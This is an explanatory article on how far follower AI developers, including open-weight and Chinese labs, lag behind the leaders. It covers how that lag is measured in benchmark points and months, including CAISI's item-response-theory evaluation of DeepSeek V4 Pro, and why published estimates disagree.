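# The capability gap between leading and smaller AI developers, and what it implies for debates on AI safety

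## Leading and smaller AI developers

AI developers are the companies, universities and non-profit institutes that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. At any given time, a few developers have models clearly more capable than everyone else's, and most of the others release models that match what the best could do some months earlier. The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date, on a stated measure. Leading developers are those at or very near the frontier, and the rest are followers. Smaller developers have far less computing power and money than the leaders, so they are usually followers, but a follower can also be large. Meta, for example, is a follower and is among the richest companies in the world.

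The capability gap matters to debates about AI safety because it affects who sees a new risk first and how soon everyone else has the capability that creates it. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the leading developers' models, where only their own staff and the outsiders they admit can study them. For example, Anthropic had the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR test its Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Once other developers catch up, the same abilities may exist in models that nobody monitors. People also cite the size of the lead when debating whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. In *Why the US May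 Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

### How developers train, test and release a model

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs text through the network one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well and has acquired a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming skill. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further,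 using examples of good answers and tasks that the model attempts by trial and error, with a score for each attempt.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For pre-training there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, uses 37 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek reported training its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for the finished model in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The figure covers only the training of the released model. Developers also need chips to serve users and run experiments, and experiments take most of the compute that AI companies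 buy.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, so that testers can compare different models. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, has 132 programming tasks set in real open-source projects. Grading depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Cognition keeps the tasks private because a model that had seen the answers in training could score well without being able to do the work. In late October 2026, the best model scored 46% and the best model with downloadable weights scored 28%.

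Those scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently and combines FrontierCode with eight other benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up a quarter of the index. Each score is for a model at a particular setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 at its lowest effort level and 58 at its highest. Epoch AI instead uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and places every model on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary (Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between models are meaningful.

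Developers also have to decide how to release their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own machines and train them further. A closed model's parameters stay on the developer's servers and customers send their requests there, which lets the developer watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. The developer cannot do any of this with weights that others have already copied. Access to closed models also varies. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic restricts it largely to organisations that have passed its checks. At the other extreme, a few groups publish their training data and code along with the weights.

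### The developers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Claude Fable 5.2 tops the Intelligence Index at 65 points, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Behind it come OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable and Astra hold the top two places on the ECI as well. (The top is a relative position. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.)

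The ranking among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can change within weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index on 27 October with 58 points but was fourth three weeks later. Google's best model in October scored 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone grouping developers that week could reasonably have left Google out of the leading group, but Google released Carbon within a fortnight.

The order also depends on the measure used. On Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, Google held the first three places in the last full week of November. Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, level on points with the third-placed model, Fable 5.2 came eighth, and no OpenAI model made the top ten. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of these rankings, cautions that the votes record what users like rather than what models can do. Task-based indices are the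 better guide for questions about risk, though their scores are averages that depend on which tasks their makers chose.

Meta is the hardest to place of the large companies behind the leaders. Muse Wonder, the version that outside programmers can build on, scores 44 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Muse Wonder Full, which Meta sells only inside its own coding assistant, scored 56, but on a ten-benchmark version of the index, as Diario TI's *Meta lanza Muse Wonder y limita Wonder Full a dos planes* notes. The October results on the current nine-benchmark version put it at 50 or lower, because the five models that scored above Gemini's 50 all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, which now releases its Grok models under the name SpaceXAI, has had enormous computing power but no lasting lead;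 Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models, while Apple has turned to Google's Gemini for the models behind its AI features, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026).

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models), and all three made their names with open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, with 47 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Although it trails the leading models overall, in October it had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding benchmarks. Large Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi, also train models.

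Smaller Western developers include Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto and Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco. There is little public evidence about them. Artificial Analysis' written account of its October results mentions neither Mistral nor Cohere. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small entered Arena's web programming ranking at 28th in late November, one place above Grok 4.7, which comes from one of the best-funded AI companies in America, and two above a model from the phone manufacturer Xiaomi. The three were roughly tied on web programming, since five points separated them and the ranking's margins of error run from about six points to sixteen.

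The last group is the non-profit and academic developers that publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle releases its Olmo models with the training data, code and intermediate versions, and Swiss universities did much the same with Apertus in 2025. They do this so that other scientists can study how a model came to be as it is. These developers compete more on efficiency than for the top of a ranking. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens.

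### Small, open and Chinese

An AI developer's size, openness and nationality are separate attributes, but public discussion often treats small versus large developers, open versus closed weights, and Chinese versus American developers as the same comparison. This may be because the groups overlap and DeepSeek is a small Chinese developer with open weights.

| Developer | Country | Kind of organisation | Example | Weights |
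|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | leading developer | Claude Fable 5.2 | closed |
| Amazon | United States | very large company | its 2026 open-weight model | open |
| Alibaba | China | very large company | Qwen4-Max | closed |
| Z.ai | China | smaller developer | GLM-5.3 | open |
| Allen Institute for AI | United States | non-profit institute | Olmo 3 | open, with data and code |

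Nearly all published lag figures compare open models with closed ones, or models from different countries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, reports that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Neither figure measures how far small developers lag, and both provide only limited evidence about them.

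A reported lag for "open models" is most useful as a lower bound for individual developers. It measures the best open model at each date, whoever made it, so every other open developer is at least that far behind. The distance between the best and the next can be large. On the October index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, while DeepSeek's and Z.ai's best models both scored 32. Taking "open models are four months behind" as a description of a typical open developer therefore overstates how advanced that developer is. The figure may also understate the lag of the best open model, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the benchmarks, which would make the true gap wider than the scores suggest.

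The measured gap between open and closed models can also change when developers switch between open and closed releases, even if no developer gets better or worse. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open weights in a 2024 essay, but Meta's strongest model is now closed. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has lately leaned towards closed ones. In Artificial Analysis's October results, the gap also depended on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as open, because Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best open model was 12 points behind the leader if Kimi K3.1 Pro is included, and 26 points behind if it isn't.

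The national comparison has a different limitation. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, so the figure compares the best Chinese model with the best in the world. It leaves out Mistral and Cohere, which are neither Chinese nor American, and the many American developers that are behind, from Meta to university laboratories. It does include Alibaba and Tencent, which are large companies. Chinese developers also face some constraints that a start-up in Paris does not, especially American export controls on chips.

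Still, the two figures are some evidence about size, because many of the open and Chinese developers have much less computing power than the leaders. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. The figures show roughly how close the most successful of the less wealthy developers can get to the leaders. Measuring the lag of a particular small developer requires scores for its own models. These are often unavailable, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score, and concentrates on models that might plausibly be at the frontier. A model built for one narrow job may also score low on a general index while being very good at that job.

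Open weights also complicate the idea of a small developer, because some companies build on another developer's model. Cognition, an American company, made its SWE-2.1 coding model by further training an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to a report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. A company that does this can start from the best open weights available, at a fraction of what it cost to develop them. Its general capabilities will be close to those of the model it started from, so the lag of open models is a fair first estimate of its own lag, but not of the lag of a developer that trains from scratch, as Mistral and the Allen Institute do.

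## What it means to be months behind

The time by which a follower is behind is its capability lag, which comes from subtracting one date from another:

capability lag = D − T

D is the date on which the follower released its model. T is the earliest date on which any released model had reached the same score or a higher one. The formula comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that plots the lag of every record-setting open model. In June 2026, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. The first closed model to score that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2 had a lag of 3.4 months. (yaroslavvb looks only at closed models when finding T. This makes no difference as long as closed models hold the record.)

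The idea of measuring a gap in time is older than language models. In *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, Sicherl (2011) calls this measure "time distance" and recommends it as an easily understood complement to the usual comparison of levels on the same date.

### The lag and the score gap

On a graph of ECI scores over time, the frontier is a line of steps. It stays flat until a developer releases a model with a record score, then jumps. Moonshot's best score forms a second, lower line of steps. That line jumped to 157.3 on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to the scores Epoch AI published in September.

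The score gap is the vertical distance from that point up to the frontier. It is 5.2 points, because the frontier is then at 162.5, the score of Claude Fable 5. The lag is the horizontal distance from the same point back to the frontier. It is 133 days, reaching back to 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro raised the frontier from 156.2 to 158.6.

The lag doesn't measure how much the frontier has improved since T. The best closed model scored 60 in June, but GLM-5.2 would have been 3.4 months behind even if that score had been 52 or 90. A large advance by a leading developer therefore widens the score gap immediately but doesn't change the lag of any existing model. The score gap shows how much better the best model is today, while the lag is the better guide to how long only the leaders have a new ability.

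### On release day and today

The lag also depends on the day you measure it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, a post from 3 December, Raschka (2026) compared open models with the closed frontier on the Progress Index. Much like the ECI, this index combines Artificial Analysis' tests into one estimate of general capability, according to the company's *AI Trends*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published its model's weights on 4 November, so the model was 64 days behind on release. By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed.

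The release-day lag is D − T, and the current lag is today's date minus T. The current lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases something better, so the release-day figure is the smallest lag for a given model. On the ECI, Moonshot was 153 days behind when it released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Its lag had grown to 239 days by 15 July, and the release of Kimi K3 the next day cut it to 133.

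Current lags are also the fairer way to compare two developers, because both are measured on the same date. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model in Raschka's comparison, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its own, earlier release, a difference of 111 days. On 3 December, the current lags were 177 and 93 days, a difference of 84 days. That is the time between the releases of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the models whose levels Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached.

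Even the release date can be ambiguous. Inc. Russia reported that customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November. Counting from 23 October, the release lag was 52 days. The October date is the right one for judging what Moonshot can build, but the November date is the right one for judging when anyone could run the model without supervision.

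### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these lags are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. People who worry about a new capability spreading usually want the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and points out that the forward-looking lag is a forecast, because T is known but D is the release date of a model that doesn't exist yet. That date depends on the follower's future computing power and talent, and on how much AI itself speeds up the work.

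The time since the leader passed a follower's current level can differ a lot from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best Chinese model that day, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, scored 144.8, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed 3.7 months earlier. A forecast based on that gap would have put a Chinese model at GPT-5's level by the end of November. The first to reach it was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, on 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5.

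scaling01 found a similar difference in July 2026. Kimi K3's score lay between those of two earlier frontier models, so its backward-looking lag was 4.4 months counted from the one above and 5.3 months from the one below. (Smooth trend lines through the American and Chinese records put the lag at 6.1 months.) For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 took Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April, estimated its ECI at 161, and asked when Chinese models would get there. Moonshot's own trend pointed to 23 December 2026, or 8.6 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval from 7 November to 22 February. The trend for the best Chinese model from any developer pointed to March 2027, or 11 months.

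Moonshot may have matched Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro three days before the forecast interval began, and the model scored higher on Raschka's index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. This is only a loose test of the forecast, which was for the ECI rather than Raschka's index.

Forecasts can also overstate how quickly the gap will close. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag of open models on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, doubted this because the average lag over 18 separate measures had stayed flat at just under five months. The doubts seem justified. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro,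 the best open model, by 368 points to 337 in Raschka's comparison, though that comparison uses the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index.

A forward-looking lag is hard to predict because the distance between followers and leaders changes. Chinese models have been between four and 14 months behind American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The frontier's path is uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176 ECI points, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the recent pace.

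### Turning points into months

If the frontier rose in a straight line, converting a score gap into a lag would be a simple division:

lag ≈ score gap ÷ points gained per year

The four-month lag of the best open models seems too short for the gap in their scores. In the May 2026 analysis behind that figure, Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 ECI points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months, or 6.4 months at 15 points a year. Epoch also compared the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

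| How to express the gap in time | Months |
|---|---|
| Average lag, counting statistical ties as catching up | 4 |
| Average lag, requiring the open model to have the higher score | 6 |
| 8 points at 14 points a year | 6.9 |
| Time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 |

Epoch's method explains most of the difference. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up, so a model that lost 94 times out of 100 would count as level. The 8-point figure is the average daily difference between the best score and the best open score, with no allowance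 for statistical uncertainty.

When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag was six months. This version matches D − T, with the current date in place of D. The four-month figure is better read as roughly the shortest lag consistent with the data.

Epoch doesn't discuss the remaining difference of about one month, between six and 6.9. Rounding could explain it, because a gap of 7.5 points would round to 8 but convert to 6.4 months, which would round to six. Epoch's 90% interval for the score gap is also wide, at 7 to 11 points, which converts to a range of six to more than nine months.

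GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8.5 months apart because the frontier advances in steps. After GPT-5, the frontier hardly moved until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On the day GPT-5.5 came out, a follower with exactly GPT-5's score would have been 8.5 months behind, while one that scored one point higher would have been 5.1 months behind. The two models are therefore a good example of an 8-point gap but a poor example of a four-month gap.

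Converting points to months can also go wrong if the conversion uses the wrong rate of progress. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that ten points mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but developers have not gained points at a constant rate. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so 8 points would have taken 16 months.

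Comparing scores from different editions of Epoch AI's scale can mislead, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as results come in. In October 2025, Epoch put the gap between open models and the frontier at three months and about 7 points, and likened it to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Those two models came out less than four months apart, so the figures seemed to agree. On the September 2026 scores, however, o3 and GPT-5 are only 3 points apart.

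### Hard cases

How far a model lags behind the frontier can depend on the skill being measured. In July 2026, Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of web interface code based on people's votes, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On FrontierMath, scaling01 noted, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Kimi K3 therefore had no lag in web interfaces, a lag of 4.4 months on the ECI and one of more than seven months in advanced mathematics.

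D − T works for each of these if the measure is stated. "Months behind" without a measure usually refers to an average, which can hide a skill in which the follower has already caught up. Dborin found that open models' lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while their lag on most other measures had grown moderately. When a risk comes from one skill, the relevant lag is the lag in that skill.

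Leading developers may also go a long time without releasing a better model. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no model beat it on the ECI until Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Three days before that, Mistral released Mistral Large, which was 5.2 points below GPT-4 and had a lag of 349 days. Kimi K3 was also 5.2 points below the frontier on its release, but its lag was 133 days. Mistral Large's lag was long largely because no better model had come out since GPT-4.

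While the leaders release no better models, every follower's current lag keeps growing even though the leaders aren't pulling away, and the score gap shrinks whenever a follower improves. The score gap is then the more informative measure, at least for released models. A leader that pauses its releases may have run out of improvements, or it may be using a better model internally.

Wide error bars cause a different problem, because the frontier's steps can turn a modest uncertainty in the score into a large one in time. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5.2 Pro had got there first and the lag on release was 7.1 months. If it is at the top, the model to beat was GPT-5.5 Pro and the lag was 2.8 months. (This treats the other models' scores as exact, which they aren't.)

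Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is an extreme example. Its score of 143.8 gives a lag of 5.8 months, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8. A score at the low end would put it more than nine months behind, while one at the high end would have set a record that stood until March 2026. Under Epoch's 5% rule, Qwen3-Max would have counted as level with GPT-5, the best model of the time, and so as having no lag. The rule favors the follower, and it does so more when Epoch's estimate of the follower's score is less precise.

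## How the lag is measured and why the figures differ

Estimates of the same model's lag can differ by months. DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and the company's own benchmark results put it level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and put V4 Pro about eight months behind. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests, but how testers run the models and combine the scores also matters.

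### Item response theory

Averaging scores, the simplest way to combine benchmarks, is fair only if every model took the same tests, and benchmarks are introduced and retired too quickly for that. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids this problem. It uses a table of which students solved which questions to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and the individual tasks in its benchmarks as the questions.

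CAISI uses the one-parameter version, which statisticians also call the Rasch model:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the chance that the model solves the task. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the task, and the chance approaches 100% as ability rises.

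The same formula gives the odds of success, p / (1 − p), as e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A 400-point lead on this scale means ten times the odds of success on any task, and a 200-point lead means about three times.

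Both the abilities and the difficulties are unknown, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Suppose a model solves three quarters of a group of equally hard tasks. Its best-fitting ability is 191 points above their difficulty, because that lead corresponds to odds of three to one. The difficulty depends in turn on how other models did, so a task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks together, giving equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

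CAISI can compare models that took partly different sets of tests because those sets overlap. However, the missing scores in the table aren't random. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes a textbook on AI measurement, points out that the pattern of missing scores is informative, because newer models tend to be more capable.

The Rasch model also assigns the same ability to two AI models that attempt the same equally weighted tasks and solve the same number, even if one solved mostly mathematics and the other mostly hacking challenges. A single number describes both well only if the tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, lists multidimensionality, where performance depends on more than one ability, as a caveat.

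To estimate the lag from these abilities, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a trend line for each country, as its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes. Each line uses only models that beat every earlier model from their own country, starting with the release of OpenAI's o1, when reasoning models reached the frontier. CAISI fits the line by least-squares regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

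If the American line is θ = a + bt, where t is the date, it reaches a Chinese model's ability θ_c at t = (θ_c − a) / b. The lag is the Chinese model's release date minus this t. The line rises steadily, while the frontier rises in steps as models are released, so the line can date an ability to a month when no model had it. CAISI therefore also names the American model that performs most similarly. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which had come out 260 days, or 8.5 months, earlier.

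### Other ways to combine scores

Epoch AI's ECI also uses item response theory, but it works with the score on a whole benchmark rather than with individual tasks. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

C_m is the model's ability (its ECI score), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. So a model must gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

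The same gap in ECI points can therefore mean a different change in the odds of success on each benchmark. With Epoch AI's 8-point gap between open and closed models, the stronger model should score 84% on ARC-AGI but only 65% on WeirdML where the weaker model is expected to score 50%. On CAISI's scale, by contrast, a given lead multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task.

Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It requires four results between 10% and 90% for an ECI score, since scores near either end barely distinguish models. The fit doesn't use release dates. CAISI runs every test itself under the same conditions, while Epoch AI combines its own runs with results from other groups' leaderboards, so the ECI draws on more evidence but from more varied test conditions.

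The Intelligence Index is a weighted average and doesn't estimate difficulty, so a rise from 50% to 55% on a test counts as much as a rise from 94% to 99%. The index is easy to understand, but changing the tests can move a developer backwards or forwards. *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) used seven tests, nearly all of them questions in science, mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and put the Chinese lag at under three months. Artificial Analysis changed its method in autumn 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models then fell slightly further behind on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model makes things up.

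Some tests inevitably have to be replaced. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, abandoned a continuous scale. They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose new tests for each. Within an era, they scaled the scores on each test so that the best was 100, then took the unweighted average.

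They then measured how long open models took to match an early closed model from each era. It took 8.5 months for o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools). They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That is a bold claim to base on three eras, especially since open models took six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the other early model of the agentic era. The catch-up time also measures the forward-looking lag, not the current one.

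METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, not by how AI models perform on it. For each model, it fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A Kimi K2 model from November 2025, for example, had a horizon of 58 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Minutes of human work are more meaningful to most people than Elo or ECI points, but the result depends on which tasks METR chose and how long its human testers took.

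### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI downloaded V4 Pro's weights and ran the model on rented cloud machines with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The full evaluation had nine benchmarks. In CTF-Archive-Diamond, a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable programs. In SWE-Bench Verified, it has to fix real faults in public software projects, and in PortBench it has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. FrontierScience contains olympiad and research-level science problems, ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles, and the three mathematics tests come from school competitions. CAISI describes two of the nine as held out: PortBench, which it built itself, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions, which only a few outside parties may have seen.

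| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
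| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | Estimated ability | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested, but its estimated ability was close to the 749 estimated for GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them.

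GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point lead means 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are one to one, so GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to one and should succeed 93% of the time. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points and should solve the same task 76% of the time.

The gaps in the table are smaller than these predictions because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. V4 Pro scored close to half on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, but GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 78%, well short of the predicted 93%. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which V4 Pro has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of solving, for an expected score of 50%. Fourteen times the odds gives GPT-5.5 chances of 43%, 93% and nearly 100%, for an expected score of 79%. The lead makes the most difference on tasks of middling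 difficulty for the weaker model, so averaging across all tasks reduces the gap.

Other results fit the single-ability model less well. A 199-point lead should be visible on FrontierScience, where all three models had plenty of room to improve, but V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. It scored 16 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6 on PortBench and 17 points lower on ARC-AGI-2.

The stated margins of error are narrow by comparison. If GPT-5's ability was also around 800, the American frontier gained 460 points in the 8.5 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. An error of 28 points in V4 Pro's ability would then change the lag by about two weeks, or by just under a month at the slower pace between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. But these margins don't reflect the choice of the nine benchmarks, and a different set could change the estimate much more.

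### Why DeepSeek's results implied two months

The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's scores, which put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The real disagreement is therefore between estimates of three to six months and eight months.

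Developers choose which results to publish, and their choice can change how capable a model looks. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five mathematics and science tests and lost the other by one point. Someone who saw only those five results would conclude that V4 Pro was at least as good as a model from February. Nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 were similarly flattering. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01, but the Intelligence Index ranked GPT-5.6 Sol higher.

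This can happen without the developer being dishonest. Teams track certain benchmarks during development, improve the model until it does well on them, and then report those benchmarks.

Training on public tests is a further cause. One form is contamination, in which questions and answers from the internet end up in a model's training data and the model partly reproduces memorized solutions instead of solving the problems. A developer can also write practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without copying any of it, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy for public tests. Lambert describes a market in such tasks, where the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

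GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the two software benchmarks (81% and 78%), but V4 Pro trailed it by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is not. One would expect this difference if V4 Pro's developers had trained it for tasks like those in SWE-Bench Verified. But V4 Pro may simply be worse at porting a whole tool, which is a different job from fixing one fault.

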